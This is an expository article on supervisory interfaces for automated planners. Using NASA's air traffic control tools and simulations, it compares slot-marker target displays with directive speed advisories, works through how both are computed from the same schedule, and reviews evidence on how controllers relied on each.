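# Supervisory interfaces for automated planners: target displays versus directive advisories

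## What can an interface show a person who supervises an automated planner?

An automated planner is software that works out a sequence, schedule or route to reach a goal under constraints. Airports use planners to decide the order in which aircraft land, and factories use them to assign jobs to machines. Usually a person supervises the planner, can change or reject its plan, and answers for the outcome. The interface determines how much of the plan the supervisor sees and in what form. Some interfaces show where things ought to be and let the supervisor work out how to get them there, while others tell the supervisor what to do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have compared such designs for decades, mostly with air traffic controllers and pilots. Designers now face the same choice when they build interfaces for supervising AI agents, which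 are systems that use a language model and software tools to take actions over many steps.

### One early aircraft, four displays

Suppose a scheduler has assigned an arriving aircraft a landing time of 14:10:00. The aircraft is flying at 210 knots, the planned speed for this point, but it is slightly too far along its route and will land at 14:09:40 if nobody intervenes. Its air traffic controller needs to know that it is 20 seconds early, because another aircraft is due to land just ahead of it.

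A target display shows where the controlled object should be, or what state it should be in, according to the plan. NASA's version for arriving aircraft is the slot marker, a circle on the radar screen showing where the aircraft would be if it were exactly on schedule. If an aircraft flying at 210 knots is 20 seconds early, the circle trails it by about 1.2 nautical miles. Callantine, Hunt and Prevot, in *Simulation Evaluation of Controller-Managed Spacing Tools under Realistic Operational Conditions*, describe how a controller uses the marker. An early aircraft is ahead of its marker and a late one is behind, and the controller compares the aircraft's position and speed with the marker's to work out an instruction. More than one instruction would work, and the circle doesn't indicate which to choose. Ignoring wind, the aircraft in this example could lose the 20 seconds by flying 10 knots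 slower for the next 23 nautical miles or 30 knots slower for the next 7.

A plan-structure display shows the steps of a plan, their order and dependencies, and sometimes the reasons for them. For landings, it is usually a timeline. *Controller Support Tools for Schedule-Based Terminal-Area Operations* (Kupfer, Callantine and colleagues, 2011) describes one with estimated arrival times down the left side and scheduled times down the right. An aircraft running 20 seconds early might appear at 14:09:40 on the left and 14:10:00 on the right, with its neighbours above and below. Resting the cursor on its callsign brings up a bracket that marks the separation it needs from the aircraft before and after it. If the bracket shows a spare minute in front, the controller may decide that the 20 seconds need no correction.

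Callantine and colleagues point out that the controller has to look away from the aircraft to read the timeline. Their alternative is an early/late indicator, a short code such as "E" and the number of seconds, in each aircraft's data tag on the radar screen. The code is more precise and the controller can read it in passing, but it covers one aircraft at a time and doesn't show the sequence around it.

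A constraint display shows which actions are allowed and which are ruled out, without recommending one. For our aircraft, it might be a speed scale with 180 to 200 knots shaded. Anything faster would bring the aircraft too close to the one in front, and anything slower would let the one behind catch up. *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface for an Approach Control Merging Task* (Bakker, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version, built for controllers who merge arrivals south of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. When the controller selects an aircraft, colours on the map show the result of turning it towards the merge point at each place ahead. Red means that it would arrive less than 5 nautical miles from another aircraft, amber between 5 and 7, and green more than 7 miles in front. The controller can also try other speeds in steps of 10 knots and see how the safe areas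 move before issuing an instruction.

A directive advisory is a message that names the action to take, such as "maintain 200 knots". *Air Traffic Controller Usage of Terminal-Area Speed Advisories* (Mercer, Prevot and Callantine, 2012) defines speed advisories as suggested speeds that, if the controller issues them, would help deliver the aircraft to the runway on schedule. The software chooses between a small speed reduction held for a long time and a large one held briefly, and the controller decides whether to pass the advisory on to the pilot.

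### The supervisor's job

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report on a workshop of the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) apply the term where people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop. A computer closes a loop when it measures a result and acts on the difference between that result and a target, as a thermostat does when it compares a room's temperature with its setting and switches the heating on. They also use the term more loosely for a computer that condenses complex data for display and turns the operator's commands into detailed control actions, without immediate feedback to the supervisor. In both forms an intelligent computer stands between the person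 and the process, and Sheridan and Hennessy compare it to a knowledgeable member of staff. The comparison is useful for thinking about displays because a manager can ask a staff member how things stand, what the options are or what to do.

Landing schedules do not fully fit the strict definition, because the scheduler predicts where each aircraft will be but cannot slow one down. The controller, who is the supervisor here, has to speak to the pilot, and can easily reject a bad advisory by not reading it out. If a planner carries out its own plan, however, the supervisor has to notice the problem and step in before the action happens.

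Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired the workshop, later divided the supervisor's work into six functions in *Automation*: planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring what it does, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. For arrivals, planning would include deciding how much spare time to leave between landings, and programming would mean entering that figure into the scheduler. Monitoring is the regular scan of the screen, diagnosis is working out that the aircraft is early because the headwind is weaker than forecast, and intervention is the instruction to slow down. The four displays help mainly with monitoring, diagnosis and intervention, though not equally. "Maintain 200 knots" supports intervention but contributes almost nothing to diagnosis. A timeline helps more with diagnosis, at least in judging whether the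 error matters.

### Which part of the work each display automates

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The framework follows four stages of human information processing: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do a little or a lot of the work at each stage.

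These steps can be seen in a set of aids that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch built for a simulated life-support system (*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 2012). When a fault occurred, the simplest aid gave the operator a diagnosis, which is analysis. A more automated aid added a list of actions to take, which is choice. The most automated aid carried out those actions itself once the operator had confirmed them. In their terms, the degree of automation rises when software does more within a stage or takes on part of a later one.

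The displays of the early aircraft can go on the same scale:

| Display | What the planner has settled | What the controller still does | Furthest stage automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline (plan-structure) | Landing order and times | Judges whether the error matters, chooses a correction, issues it | Choice for the order; analysis for the correction |
| Slot marker (target) | Landing time, and so the right position now | Chooses a correction, issues it | Choice for the goal; analysis for the means |
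| Shaded speeds (constraint) | Which speeds are safe | Picks one, issues it | Analysis, and the part of choice that consists in ruling things out |
| "Maintain 200 knots" (directive advisory) | The speed | Accepts or rejects it, issues it | Choice |

A target display is a hybrid because it shows the planner's decision about the goal but leaves the means to the person. The position of the slot marker's circle, for example, reflects the scheduler's decision that an aircraft will land at 14:10, behind one particular aircraft and in front of another. The controller still decides how to get the aircraft into the circle.

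A supervisor who works from a target is therefore better placed to catch some of the planner's mistakes than others. If the wind forecast is wrong and flying at 200 knots will not lose enough time, a controller watching the circle sees that the aircraft is not dropping back into it and slows it further. But if the scheduler has put the aircraft in a poor order, the circle is in the wrong place, and a conscientious controller who fills it carries out the mistake. A timeline gives the controller a better chance of catching this second mistake because it shows the order.

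Older human-factors writing uses a simpler pair of terms. A status display, such as a cockpit message that ice has formed on the tail, shows the condition of a system. A command display, such as a message to raise the flaps, shows the response to make. Andre and Wickens used the terms this way in *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems*, where people did a flight-control task with an indicator in one format or the other. The directive advisory is clearly a command display, and the early/late indicator is a status display. Targets and constraints are harder to classify. A slot marker shows an aircraft's condition only by contrast with where the aircraft should be, and the planner sets that position. The shaded speed scale is about responses but doesn't command any of them.

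The stages are useful for sorting displays, but perhaps not for predicting what people will do with them. In a reply to another researcher's critique, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may describe operators of complex systems poorly, and that how people and automation interact probably depends on more than human information processing. Two advisories at the same stage can also differ a good deal in their timing, their wording, or how often they are wrong, and the table above does not show these differences.

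### Relying on the planner too much or too little

Over-reliance means following automation when the person would have done better not to. If the advised 200 knots rests on an outdated wind forecast, and the controller would have correctly picked 190 without the advice, then a controller who issues 200 has over-relied. Under-reliance is the reverse, as when a controller ignores sound advice and turns the aircraft off its route to lose time, and it lands a minute late. Much of the literature calls these misuse and disuse, terms supplied by Parasuraman and Riley, who trace monitoring failures and biased decisions to misuse.

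People can make both mistakes with target displays too. For example, a controller relies too much on the schedule if they slow an aircraft to put it back in its target circle when there is a spare minute in front of it and a queue building up behind.

Manzey and colleagues describe automation bias, a term from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, as deciding under the strong influence of automated advice without thoroughly analyzing the other information available. For example, a controller might read "200 knots" in the data tag and issue it without checking the gap to the aircraft in front. If the advice is wrong, following it is a commission error. Manzey and colleagues distinguish two ways this error happens. Some people never look at the other information, a lapse closely related to complacency, which is the insufficient monitoring of a machine that normally works. Others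 look, find that the information contradicts the advice, and follow the advice anyway. Displaying the gap prominently may help a controller who does not look, but it will probably do little for one who looks and then defers.

Automation bias can be present for months without any over-reliance, as long as the advice is right. Over-reliance is hard to identify because it depends on what the person would have done alone. If the advice is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a controller working alone is right in 85, then always following the advice reduces the controller's mistakes from 15 to 5. In some of those 5 cases the controller's own judgement would have been better, and by the definition those are cases of over-reliance. Always following the advice was still sensible, unless the controller had some way to tell when it was wrong. Much of the disagreement about displays is over whether anything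 on the screen provides a way to tell.

### What an advisory saves, and what a target keeps

The main tradeoff is that an advisory saves the supervisor work, while a target display keeps the supervisor working out the action. Kupfer and colleagues make the same distinction when they class speed advisories as a far-term tool, further from current practice than timelines or slot markers, because an advisory recommends a solution and the other tools leave the controller to find one. With a slot marker, the controller has to judge the distance to the circle, pick a speed, decide how long to hold it, and check later whether it is working. This takes little effort for one aircraft, but the effort adds up when the controller is handling a dozen at once.

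The case for leaving the work with the person is that automation can fail. Manzey and colleagues describe the usual worry, called out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. People who no longer work out the action themselves lose track of the situation and lose the skill, and then have to take over when the automation fails. Theorists have expected performance and workload to improve as the degree of automation rises, but because of this risk they have often recommended a medium degree as the best compromise.

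Bakker and colleagues raise a different objection, that advisories may save less effort than they appear to. Asking people to accept or reject single computed advisories can disturb their workflow, and trying to understand the reason for the advice can add to their workload. A controller who wants to know why the number is 200 has to reconstruct the problem that the software has just solved. On this view, an advisory saves the most effort when the supervisor does not check it, which is also when a wrong advisory does the most harm.

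Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A controller who is given a speed of 200 knots only has to judge whether it is about right and whether it is safe. But how easy that is depends on what else is on the screen. In the NASA tools, the speed advisory replaces the early/late code in the data tag, so a controller who wants to see the 20-second schedule error behind the advice has to look at the slot marker or the timeline, which both stay on the display.

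## How are a target and an advisory computed from the same plan?

NASA's Controller-Managed Spacing tools, built for controllers who handle arrivals in the busy airspace around an airport, use an aircraft's estimated and scheduled arrival times to compute both a slot marker and a speed advisory. The slot marker is a circle on the map, and the advisory is a speed for the controller to issue. The calculation for a single aircraft is simple arithmetic. Some of its assumptions affect both displays, and others affect only the speed.

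### Setting the schedule

In NASA's simulations, arriving aircraft fly published routes through named points called waypoints, and a chart gives the speed or altitude for crossing many of them. The software predicts the rest of the flight from the flight plan, the charted speeds, the planned landing speed and the forecast wind. It uses this prediction to estimate the time of arrival, which it recalculates as the aircraft moves.

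A scheduler then gives each aircraft a landing time. Credeur and Capron (1989), in *Simulation Evaluation of TIMER, a Time-Based, Terminal Air Traffic, Flow-Management Concept*, state a simple version of the rule for TIMER, an earlier NASA system. The scheduled time is either the aircraft's own estimate if nothing delays it, or the scheduled time of the aircraft in front plus the required separation and a buffer, whichever is later. Suppose the aircraft in front lands at 14:08:15, safe separation takes 90 seconds and the buffer is 15 seconds. The next aircraft can land at 14:10:00 at the earliest. If its own estimate is 14:09:40, it is 20 seconds early for the 14:10:00 slot it is given.

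The buffer exists because aircraft miss their scheduled times. Credeur and Capron set it at 1.65 times the standard deviation of the error in the gap between successive landings, which keeps separation violations below 5 per cent. They put that standard deviation at about 26 seconds for manual control at the time, which would need a buffer of 43 seconds. Reducing the standard deviation to 10 seconds would cut the buffer to about 17 seconds. More precise control therefore lets more aircraft land per hour, which is why people build tools to correct errors as small as 20 seconds.

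The scheduler has to stop adjusting scheduled times at some point. In the simulation that Kupfer and colleagues ran, the software froze each scheduled time 20 minutes ahead, so controllers had a steady target even though the estimate could still change. *Initial Investigations of Controller Tools and Procedures for Schedule-Based Arrival Operations*, by Callantine, Cabrall and colleagues, describes a later version that also sets times for the points where routes merge and for the edge of the terminal airspace. This version divides any delay among these stages so that speed changes can keep aircraft separated, and it puts the large delays at high altitude, where they usually waste less fuel.

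### Placing the marker

To place the slot marker, the software first calculates the time left until the scheduled landing. It then centres the circle on the point on the published route from which the flight would take that long to land, at the charted speeds and in the forecast wind.

In Kupfer and colleagues' simulation, the circle's radius was the distance an aircraft covers in 7.5 seconds at the charted speed. As the charted speed drops, the radius shrinks, to about a quarter of a nautical mile on final approach, and the gap between an early aircraft and its marker shrinks in the same proportion. An aircraft 20 seconds early is therefore about 2.7 radii from the centre at any charted speed, so a controller can judge the time error from the display without converting miles into seconds.

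The display also shows the marker's airspeed beside the marker and the aircraft's airspeed beside the aircraft. A controller can compare the two to tell whether the aircraft is closing on its circle.

### Finding the speed

The advisory is meant to remove the whole timing error with a single instruction. The software looks for one speed that the aircraft can adopt immediately and hold until it has to slow down for a charted speed at a later waypoint. The aircraft then returns to the charted speeds, and the software predicts that it will land on time. The advisory gives that speed and waypoint. Mercer and colleagues give the example "210 CARBN", which the controller can read to the pilot as "maintain 210 knots until CARBN".

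Kupfer and colleagues' version displayed an advisory only if the schedule error was more than five seconds and the software could find a speed that would correct it by the outer marker, a point on final approach. Otherwise the data tag showed the early/late indicator instead. The indicator could therefore appear either because the aircraft needed no correction or because it was so far off schedule that no permitted speed would correct it, and the controller had to read the number of seconds to tell which.

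An aircraft can also trigger an advisory while inside its circle, because the advisory threshold of five seconds is less than the circle's radius of 7.5 seconds. The earlier version in *Controller-Managed Spacing* (Kupfer, Callantine and colleagues, 2010) used ten seconds for both, so the advisory appeared as the aircraft left the circle.

Advisories change as the aircraft flies on, because a shorter remaining distance requires a bigger speed change to correct the same error. Mercer and colleagues describe an early aircraft that fails to slow down. The chart has it flying at 210 knots, then crossing the waypoint GAATE at 180 and the waypoint JETSA at 170. The software first advises "190 GAATE", then "180 GAATE". It skips "170 GAATE" because the pilot would have to slow to 170 and then speed up again to cross GAATE at 180, which neither pilots nor controllers want. Instead it advises "180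 JETSA", which keeps the aircraft slow for longer. If the error persists until even flying at 170 knots all the way to JETSA would not correct it, an early/late indicator such as "E 0:54" replaces the advisory.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They assume still air, so that airspeed equals ground speed, and ignore the time an aircraft takes to slow down. The aircraft is 20 seconds early and has 20 nautical miles to fly at a charted 210 knots before the waypoint where the advice ends.

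| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the waypoint at the charted speed | 20 miles ÷ 210 knots | 343 seconds |
| Time to the waypoint according to the schedule | 343 + 20 seconds | 363 seconds |
| Distance ahead of the marker's centre | 210 knots × 20 seconds | 1.17 miles |
| Radius of the marker | 210 knots × 7.5 seconds | 0.44 miles |
| Speed that removes the error | 20 miles ÷ 363 seconds | 198 knots |

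A controller wouldn't ask a pilot to fly 198 knots. The NASA tools gave speed advice in steps of 5 or 10 knots, so the advisory would be 200 knots. At that speed the aircraft takes 360 seconds and is still about 3 seconds early, which is harmless.

Speed control also has a limit. If 180 knots is the slowest acceptable speed before the waypoint, an aircraft can lose at most 57 seconds with 20 miles to run and 29 seconds with 10. One instruction could correct a 40-second error at 20 miles, but at 10 miles the controller would have to turn the aircraft off its route or keep it slow beyond the waypoint.

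Now suppose the headwind is 10 knots stronger than forecast. The pilot flies 200 knots as advised, but the aircraft's ground speed is only 190 knots, so it takes 379 seconds to reach the waypoint and arrives about 16 seconds late. The aircraft had been running early, and following the advice exactly has made it late.

### What the forecast error looks like on each display

The target circle depends on the same wind forecast as the advisory, so an error in the forecast makes both wrong. An aircraft in the centre of its circle will be late if the headwind ahead is stronger than forecast. But the circle moves along the route at the forecast ground speed and the aircraft moves at its actual ground speed, so the controller can see them drift apart.

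In the example, the marker moves at 210 knots and the aircraft at 200, so the marker should gain on the aircraft at 10 knots. After three minutes, the aircraft should still be 0.67 miles ahead of the marker's centre. With the extra headwind, the marker gains at 20 knots and the aircraft is only 0.17 miles ahead. A controller who notices this can infer that something is slowing the aircraft and act before it is late.

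The advisory responds less helpfully to the same movement. At the three-minute point, the software still uses the forecast wind and calculates that the aircraft would be 3 seconds early if it returned to the charted speed. That error is too small for an advisory, so the advisory disappears. But the pilot is still under instruction to hold 200 knots until the waypoint, which would make the aircraft 16 seconds late. Even if the controller tells the pilot to return to 210 knots at once, the aircraft will be about 6 seconds late.

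The aircraft would have to fly 220 knots to keep level with the marker in this wind. Kupfer and colleagues' simulation included forecasts that were wrong by 10 knots in either direction, and one controller reported keeping some aircraft 10 knots above the charted speeds to make the schedule work. The screen also let controllers check the wind directly, because it showed each aircraft's airspeed and ground speed. If the difference between the two at a given height did not match the forecast, the forecast was wrong.

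A controller can't tell from the drift alone why an aircraft has left its marker circle. The pilot may have been slow to respond, or the software may model that type of aircraft poorly. In the 2010 simulation, some aircraft that were on time at the outer marker drifted out of their circles in the last few miles because the software had predicted the final approach inaccurately. The circles were a worse guide there, although the 2011 paper suggests that controllers were probably using the spacing between aircraft by then.

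### The advisory's extra assumptions

To advise a speed, the software must settle several details that it can leave open when it draws a target circle. The effect of rounding is the easiest to measure. With steps of 10 knots, the advised speed can differ from the exact one by up to 5 knots, which changes the arrival time by about 9 seconds over 20 miles at around 200 knots. Steps of 5 knots would halve that error, but they didn't fit the way controllers gave instructions, and the controllers in Mercer and colleagues' simulations never used them.

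The advisory is also computed as if someone will act on it immediately. A short delay has little effect on a speed change. If the pilot in the example takes 15 seconds to respond, the aircraft loses less than one second of the intended correction. Delay has a much larger effect on a turn. An aircraft flying away from the runway before it turns back adds roughly two seconds to its flight for every second of delay, one going out and one coming back. TIMER advised on turns as well as speeds, so its designers included an expected response time for the controller and the pilot in the arrival estimate.

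Credeur and Capron tested such assumptions in a computer simulation of arrivals at Denver. Rounding headings to the nearest 10 degrees added less than a second to the standard deviation of the gap between landings, and wind errors of up to 8 knots added at most 3.4 seconds. Final-approach speed mattered more. It depends on the aircraft's load, which air traffic control did not know. They estimated a standard deviation of 8 to 12 seconds if the speed was known and 16 to 20 seconds if it was not. These figures are for TIMER, but the later tools have the same weakness. NASA's researchers assumed that the software would know each planned landing speed, and Kupfer and colleagues were unsure that this information would be available in the near term. An error in this speed affects the estimate, and therefore both the marker and the advisory.

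The assumption about where a correction should be complete is different, because it concerns how controllers divide the work. Several controllers handle an arriving aircraft in turn, each in their own sector of airspace. The software allowed a correction to be spread over a long distance, so the waypoint in the advisory sometimes lay in the next controller's sector. But controllers wanted to fix an aircraft's error before handing it over. For a second simulation, NASA changed the software so that corrections had to end at the edge of a sector. Mercer and colleagues report that this created a new problem, because the controller handling the final approach often accepted aircraft before they had left the previous sector, and so saw advisories meant for the controller who had just handed them over.

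A slot marker avoids this problem. The circle doesn't depend on whether the aircraft reaches it in two minutes or ten, or on which controller brings the aircraft back. But it also doesn't show whether the aircraft can get there at all. In the worked example, an aircraft 70 seconds early would be about 4 miles ahead of its marker, and no speed of 180 knots or more would bring it back before the waypoint, yet the circle would look like any other target. The advisory software would at least have found that no speed worked and shown "E 1:10".

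### Why a late aircraft may be told to slow down

The strangest advisories come from the search for a single speed. The charted profile is 210 knots, then 180 at GAATE, then 170 at JETSA. If an aircraft is running late and the software advises "200 JETSA", the controller sees an instruction to slow a late aircraft from 210 to 200 knots.

The advice can be correct, because the aircraft flies 10 knots below the charted speed before GAATE but then stays at 200 knots where the charted speed is 180. Suppose it has 5 miles to fly before GAATE and 8 miles from there to JETSA. Ignoring the time it takes to change speed, it loses about 4 seconds on the first stretch and gains 16 on the second, so it reaches JETSA 12 seconds sooner than at the charted speeds.

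An aircraft that is 12 seconds late would thus be back on time. But the correction takes several minutes, and the error first grows to 16 seconds. The slot marker makes the advice look worse, because a late aircraft is already behind its circle and the controller has to slow it down and watch it fall further behind while the circle moves at 210 knots. The aircraft starts to catch up only after the circle has reached GAATE and slowed down. Although both displays are based on the same plan, they appear to contradict each other for a minute or more.

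The software could instead advise a higher speed, with "220 JETSA". Kupfer and colleagues point out that a flight crew may refuse, because pilots can be unwilling to accelerate so close to landing, particularly if they would have to reconfigure the aircraft. Two instructions, one for each stretch, would be easier to understand, and controllers commonly reduce speeds in steps anyway. However, the algorithm searched for a correction that fitted into one instruction.

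Another advisory looks similar but is bad advice. Aircraft below 10,000 feet may not fly faster than 250 knots. When NASA made corrections end at sector exits, some of those exits were at about 7,000 feet, so the fastest speed the software could advise was 250 knots. A late aircraft still above 10,000 feet might be flying at 300 knots, and its controller would see "250 CULVE". Mercer and colleagues note that this advisory would not get the aircraft in on time and could make it even later. Both advisories tell a late aircraft to slow down, and neither shows whether the advice is sound. The controller has to work that out from the charted speeds further along the route.

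### Where the tools came from

The first arrival displays showed the schedule. German researchers developed a planning aid called COMPAS between 1982 and 1986, according to *COMPAS* (1989), and Kupfer and colleagues credit it with introducing timelines to give controllers a better picture of the arrivals. TIMER added advice on how to meet the schedule. It calculated a speed at each of several fixed points on the route, and near the runway it displayed how early the aircraft would be if the controller gave the turn instruction immediately. Credeur and Capron preferred this to a countdown showing only the time left to give the instruction.

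A follow-up project applied the same idea to speeds in a display called DICE. If the tag read "S190" with a DICE value of 10, issuing 190 knots at that moment would make the aircraft 10 seconds late. The controller could wait for the number to fall, or issue the speed early and accept the error. Mercer and colleagues describe the later NASA advisories as having a built-in DICE value of zero, since each one should remove the whole error. In the worked example, rounding would make the true value 3 seconds early, but the controller would have no way to see this because the later design showed only the command and not its expected result.

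The same project also tried an early slot marker on the runway's extended centreline. In *Final-Approach Spacing Aids (FASA) evaluation for terminal-area, time-based air traffic control*, Credeur, Capron and colleagues tested it with twelve controllers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found that it gave less precise spacing than either DICE or a symbol marking where to issue the instruction. They tested only one marker design on final approach, so the result is weak evidence about circles that follow an aircraft along its whole route.

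Meanwhile, another NASA group was designing a system to cover the entire descent. Erzberger and Nedell (1989), in *Design of Automated System for Management of Arrival Traffic*, describe software that sends arrival estimates to a scheduler, receives scheduled times and generates instructions to meet them, much as the later tools do. Its component for the last part of the flight was the Final Approach Spacing Tool. *Design of a final approach spacing tool for TRACON air traffic control* describes how controllers could choose how much help they wanted, from a predicted time error to advice on speeds and headings. The tool could issue advice for any point on the route, so it could calculate a new correction if a pilot missed an instruction.

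The slot marker also derives from ghost images. Where two streams of aircraft converge, controllers find it hard to judge by eye whether an aircraft on one route will fit between two on the other. A ghosting display copies each aircraft's position onto the other route, so that the controller can space real aircraft against the copies as if they were all in one line. MITRE, an American research organisation, developed an early version for converging runways and later one for curved routes that measures each aircraft's distance to the merge point. Those ghosts show where another aircraft is, whereas NASA's marker shows where the aircraft itself is scheduled to be. In *Controller Managed Spacing Study*, Palmer, Callantine and colleagues (2008) set out to test whether a display of this kind, based on planned positions over time, would help controllers cope with disturbances.

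All of these aids work best when the initial errors are small. NASA's simulations generally assumed aircraft would enter the terminal area no more than 60 seconds early or 30 seconds late. The FAA's *Terminal Sequencing and Spacing* programme, which extends scheduling into the same airspace, requires aircraft to reach the boundary within 30 seconds of their scheduled time, compared with the usual guideline of 60. FAA slides from around 2022 list the programme as on hold in two FAA regions.

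## Which did air traffic controllers use when they had both?

Controllers mostly used the target. In the most direct comparison, a simulation of arrivals at Los Angeles, Kupfer and colleagues put slot markers and speed advisories on the same screen. Controllers said they used the markers 93% of the time and the advisories 30% of the time, and aircraft landed about as close to schedule without the advisories as with them. NASA's later simulations support the same conclusion. But none of these studies gave controllers speed advisories without slot markers, so they show what advisories add to the markers, not how well advisories would work alone.

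### The Los Angeles simulation

Retired controllers with 23 to 30 years' experience staffed the five positions under test. Three were feeder controllers, who take aircraft as they enter the terminal airspace, and two were final controllers, who line them up for the runway. After two and a half days of training, they worked 18 one-hour runs with 50 aircraft in each. They had to land the aircraft on schedule using only speed instructions, so that the aircraft could stay on their published routes.

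Kupfer and colleagues compared three sets of tools. The basic set was a timeline and an early/late code in each aircraft's data tag. The middle set added slot markers, and the full set added speed advisories as well. Controllers worked six runs with each set, two with an accurate wind forecast and four with a forecast that was 10 knots too strong or too weak. Every run included some tools because earlier simulations had shown a clear advantage over having none.

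The controllers did well with every set of tools. Aircraft entered the terminal area from about a minute early to half a minute late, and crossed the runway threshold 1.2 seconds early on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 seconds. The gaps between landings did not differ significantly between sets. Schedule accuracy differed significantly between the timeline alone and each of the sets with slot markers. Adding advisories to the markers made no significant difference.

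The statistics behind the timeline result are weak. Kupfer and colleagues plot the three distributions but give no average or spread for each, so it is hard to judge how much the markers helped. They also report the same t statistic, 1.97, for all five significant comparisons of schedule accuracy. This is the threshold for significance at the 5% level with 300 aircraft, and they seem to have printed it in place of the actual results. It is also too low for the 1% level they report.

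The wind errors shifted the average landing time by about three seconds, earlier in one condition and later in the other. Kupfer and colleagues contradict themselves on which condition had the stronger actual wind, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

In each run, the researchers also had one pilot on the route to each runway change speed without telling the controllers, which would have moved the landing by about 20 seconds if nobody had noticed. Controllers caught all of these changes almost immediately, including those in the third of runs that had no slot markers. Kupfer and colleagues credit the marker, which let controllers compare the aircraft's airspeed with the planned one, but that can't explain the runs without it. The aircraft's own airspeed was on the screen in every run, and that may have been enough for controllers to notice the changes.

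### What the controllers said about the tools

After each run, the controllers estimated how much they had used each tool. They estimated their use of the timeline at 93% when it was the main tool, but at only 47% and 43% in the two conditions with slot markers. They reported using the markers about equally with advisories (93%) and without them (90%). They also reported using the early/late codes more than the advisories that replaced them.

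Usefulness ratings at the end of the study followed the same order, averaging 4.6 for slot markers, 4.0 for timelines and 2.8 for speed advisories. Three controllers wanted to be able to turn the advisories off or treat them as information only, but none wanted to turn off the timeline.

Kupfer and colleagues offer three explanations for the advisories' poor showing:

- A single long correction did not suit controllers, who wanted to fix an error within their own sector and usually bring speeds down in steps.
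- Some advisories looked wrong to controllers, and flight crews might have refused others.
- When the wind forecast was wrong, controllers tended to ignore the advice and work out speeds from their own sense of the actual wind.

A better algorithm might avoid the mismatch with sectors and the odd-looking speeds, but the wind problem is harder to fix. The slot marker depended on the same forecast, yet controllers kept using it, probably because they could see an aircraft drift from its circle and allow for the wind themselves.

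The low figure for advisories also reflects how the study was set up. In training, the researchers presented the advisories as recommendations that controllers could ignore. By the time an advisory appeared, the controller could already choose a speed using a timeline, a circle and a comparison of two airspeeds. A controller with only a timeline might have found the same advisory much more useful.

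The main argument for a directive advisory is that it saves effort. The controllers had little effort to save. They rated their workload at 1.85 on average, on a scale from one to six, and the rating did not differ between toolsets. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic was fairly simple and that the scale could not pick up small changes. The results may not hold for a controller who is close to overload.

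These are the opinions of five people, and people do not always perform best with what they prefer. Performance was the same with and without advisories, so the preference did no harm, but there is also no evidence that ignoring the advisories made anyone more accurate.

### What they told the pilots

Mercer and colleagues compared the speed instructions that controllers gave pilots with the advisories on the screen, which is better evidence than recollection. They used three simulations held between June 2010 and January 2012, the first of which was the Los Angeles study. Controllers gave 7,733 speed instructions, and 85.5% of them differed from the advisory.

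Mercer and colleagues counted an instruction as modified if the controller changed either the advised speed or the waypoint. For example, if the screen showed "195 CARBN" and the controller said "maintain 200 knots until CARBN", the instruction counted as modified. Changes like this were unavoidable whenever the software advised a speed ending in five, because the controllers issued speeds only in steps of 10 knots.

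Many changes to the waypoint also had a practical reason. When feeder controllers changed both parts of the advisory, they more often named a waypoint earlier than the advised one, which corrected the error sooner. Final controllers more often named a later one, and in the second simulation they often had to, because the advisory on their screen was still meant for the previous controller.

Mercer and colleagues conclude that the advisories were somewhat useful despite their shortcomings, and that controllers managed to fit them into their work. On this reading, the 85.5% mostly reflects controllers adapting the advisories. The software proposed a rough correction, and the controller adjusted it for factors the software didn't include, such as who was responsible for the aircraft.

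The same figures are also consistent with controllers choosing speeds by looking at the slot marker and paying little attention to the advisory. Some of their instructions would then have matched the advisory by coincidence, because there are only five speeds between 170 and 210 knots in steps of 10, and two reasonable methods will often give the same one. The 14.5% of instructions that matched exactly may therefore overstate how often controllers followed the advice. Mercer and colleagues counted instructions, so their total also leaves out any advisory that a controller ignored without issuing an instruction.

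Advice to slow down a late aircraft is a useful test, since a controller who accepts it is probably not working from the circle alone. Mercer and colleagues could not directly identify the faulty advisories that could make a late aircraft even later, so they selected late aircraft whose advised speed was below their current speed. Feeder controllers issued just over a quarter of these advisories unchanged and altered both the waypoint and the speed in 56% of cases. Final controllers kept the waypoint and changed the speed in 70%. Controllers therefore sometimes followed advice that looked wrong, but these results can't show whether they should have, because the selection also includes sound advisories.

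Full acceptance rose from each simulation to the next, and controllers changed both parts less often each time. Steady improvement in the software does not explain this, because NASA changed the rule for choosing waypoints in the second simulation and went back to the old rule in the third. The third simulation also had no wind, so the forecast could not be wrong, which removed one of the controllers' main reasons for ignoring the advice. Mercer and colleagues warn that the simulations differed in their participants, aims and winds. The second simulation contributed 42 of the 55 hours with advisories, so the overall figure of 85.5% probably describes that simulation best.

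Researchers could test whether the changes were improvements by calculating when each aircraft would have landed if the controller had issued the advisory as shown, then comparing that time with the actual landing time. Mercer and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Later simulations

NASA later combined the tools with a more advanced scheduler. *Enabling Performance-Based Navigation Arrivals* (Robinson, Thipphavong and Johnson, 2015) pooled seven simulations of arrivals at Phoenix and measured how many suitably equipped aircraft stayed on their efficient published routes, without a controller turning them off course to lose time or make room.

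| What the terminal controllers had | Aircraft that stayed on their routes |
|---|---|
| Current methods, with a schedule only as far as the terminal area | 42% |
| A schedule through the terminal area, but no tools showing it | 68% |
| The same schedule, with slot markers, runways and landing order on screen | about 92% |
| All of the above, plus speed advisories and the other tools | about 92% |

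About half of the improvement came from the schedule itself. Controllers further out followed it, so aircraft reached the terminal controllers better spaced even when those controllers couldn't see the schedule. The rest came from showing the schedule on the terminal controllers' screens. Adding the speed advisories and remaining tools to the slot markers made no significant difference.

This evidence is stronger than the Los Angeles result because it comes from many more runs and controllers, but it does not show that advisories are useless. With 92% of aircraft already on their routes, there was little room to improve, and the measure does not reflect how hard the controllers had to work. The percentages also exclude aircraft that the scheduler moved to the less busy runway, because controllers routinely had to turn those off their routes.

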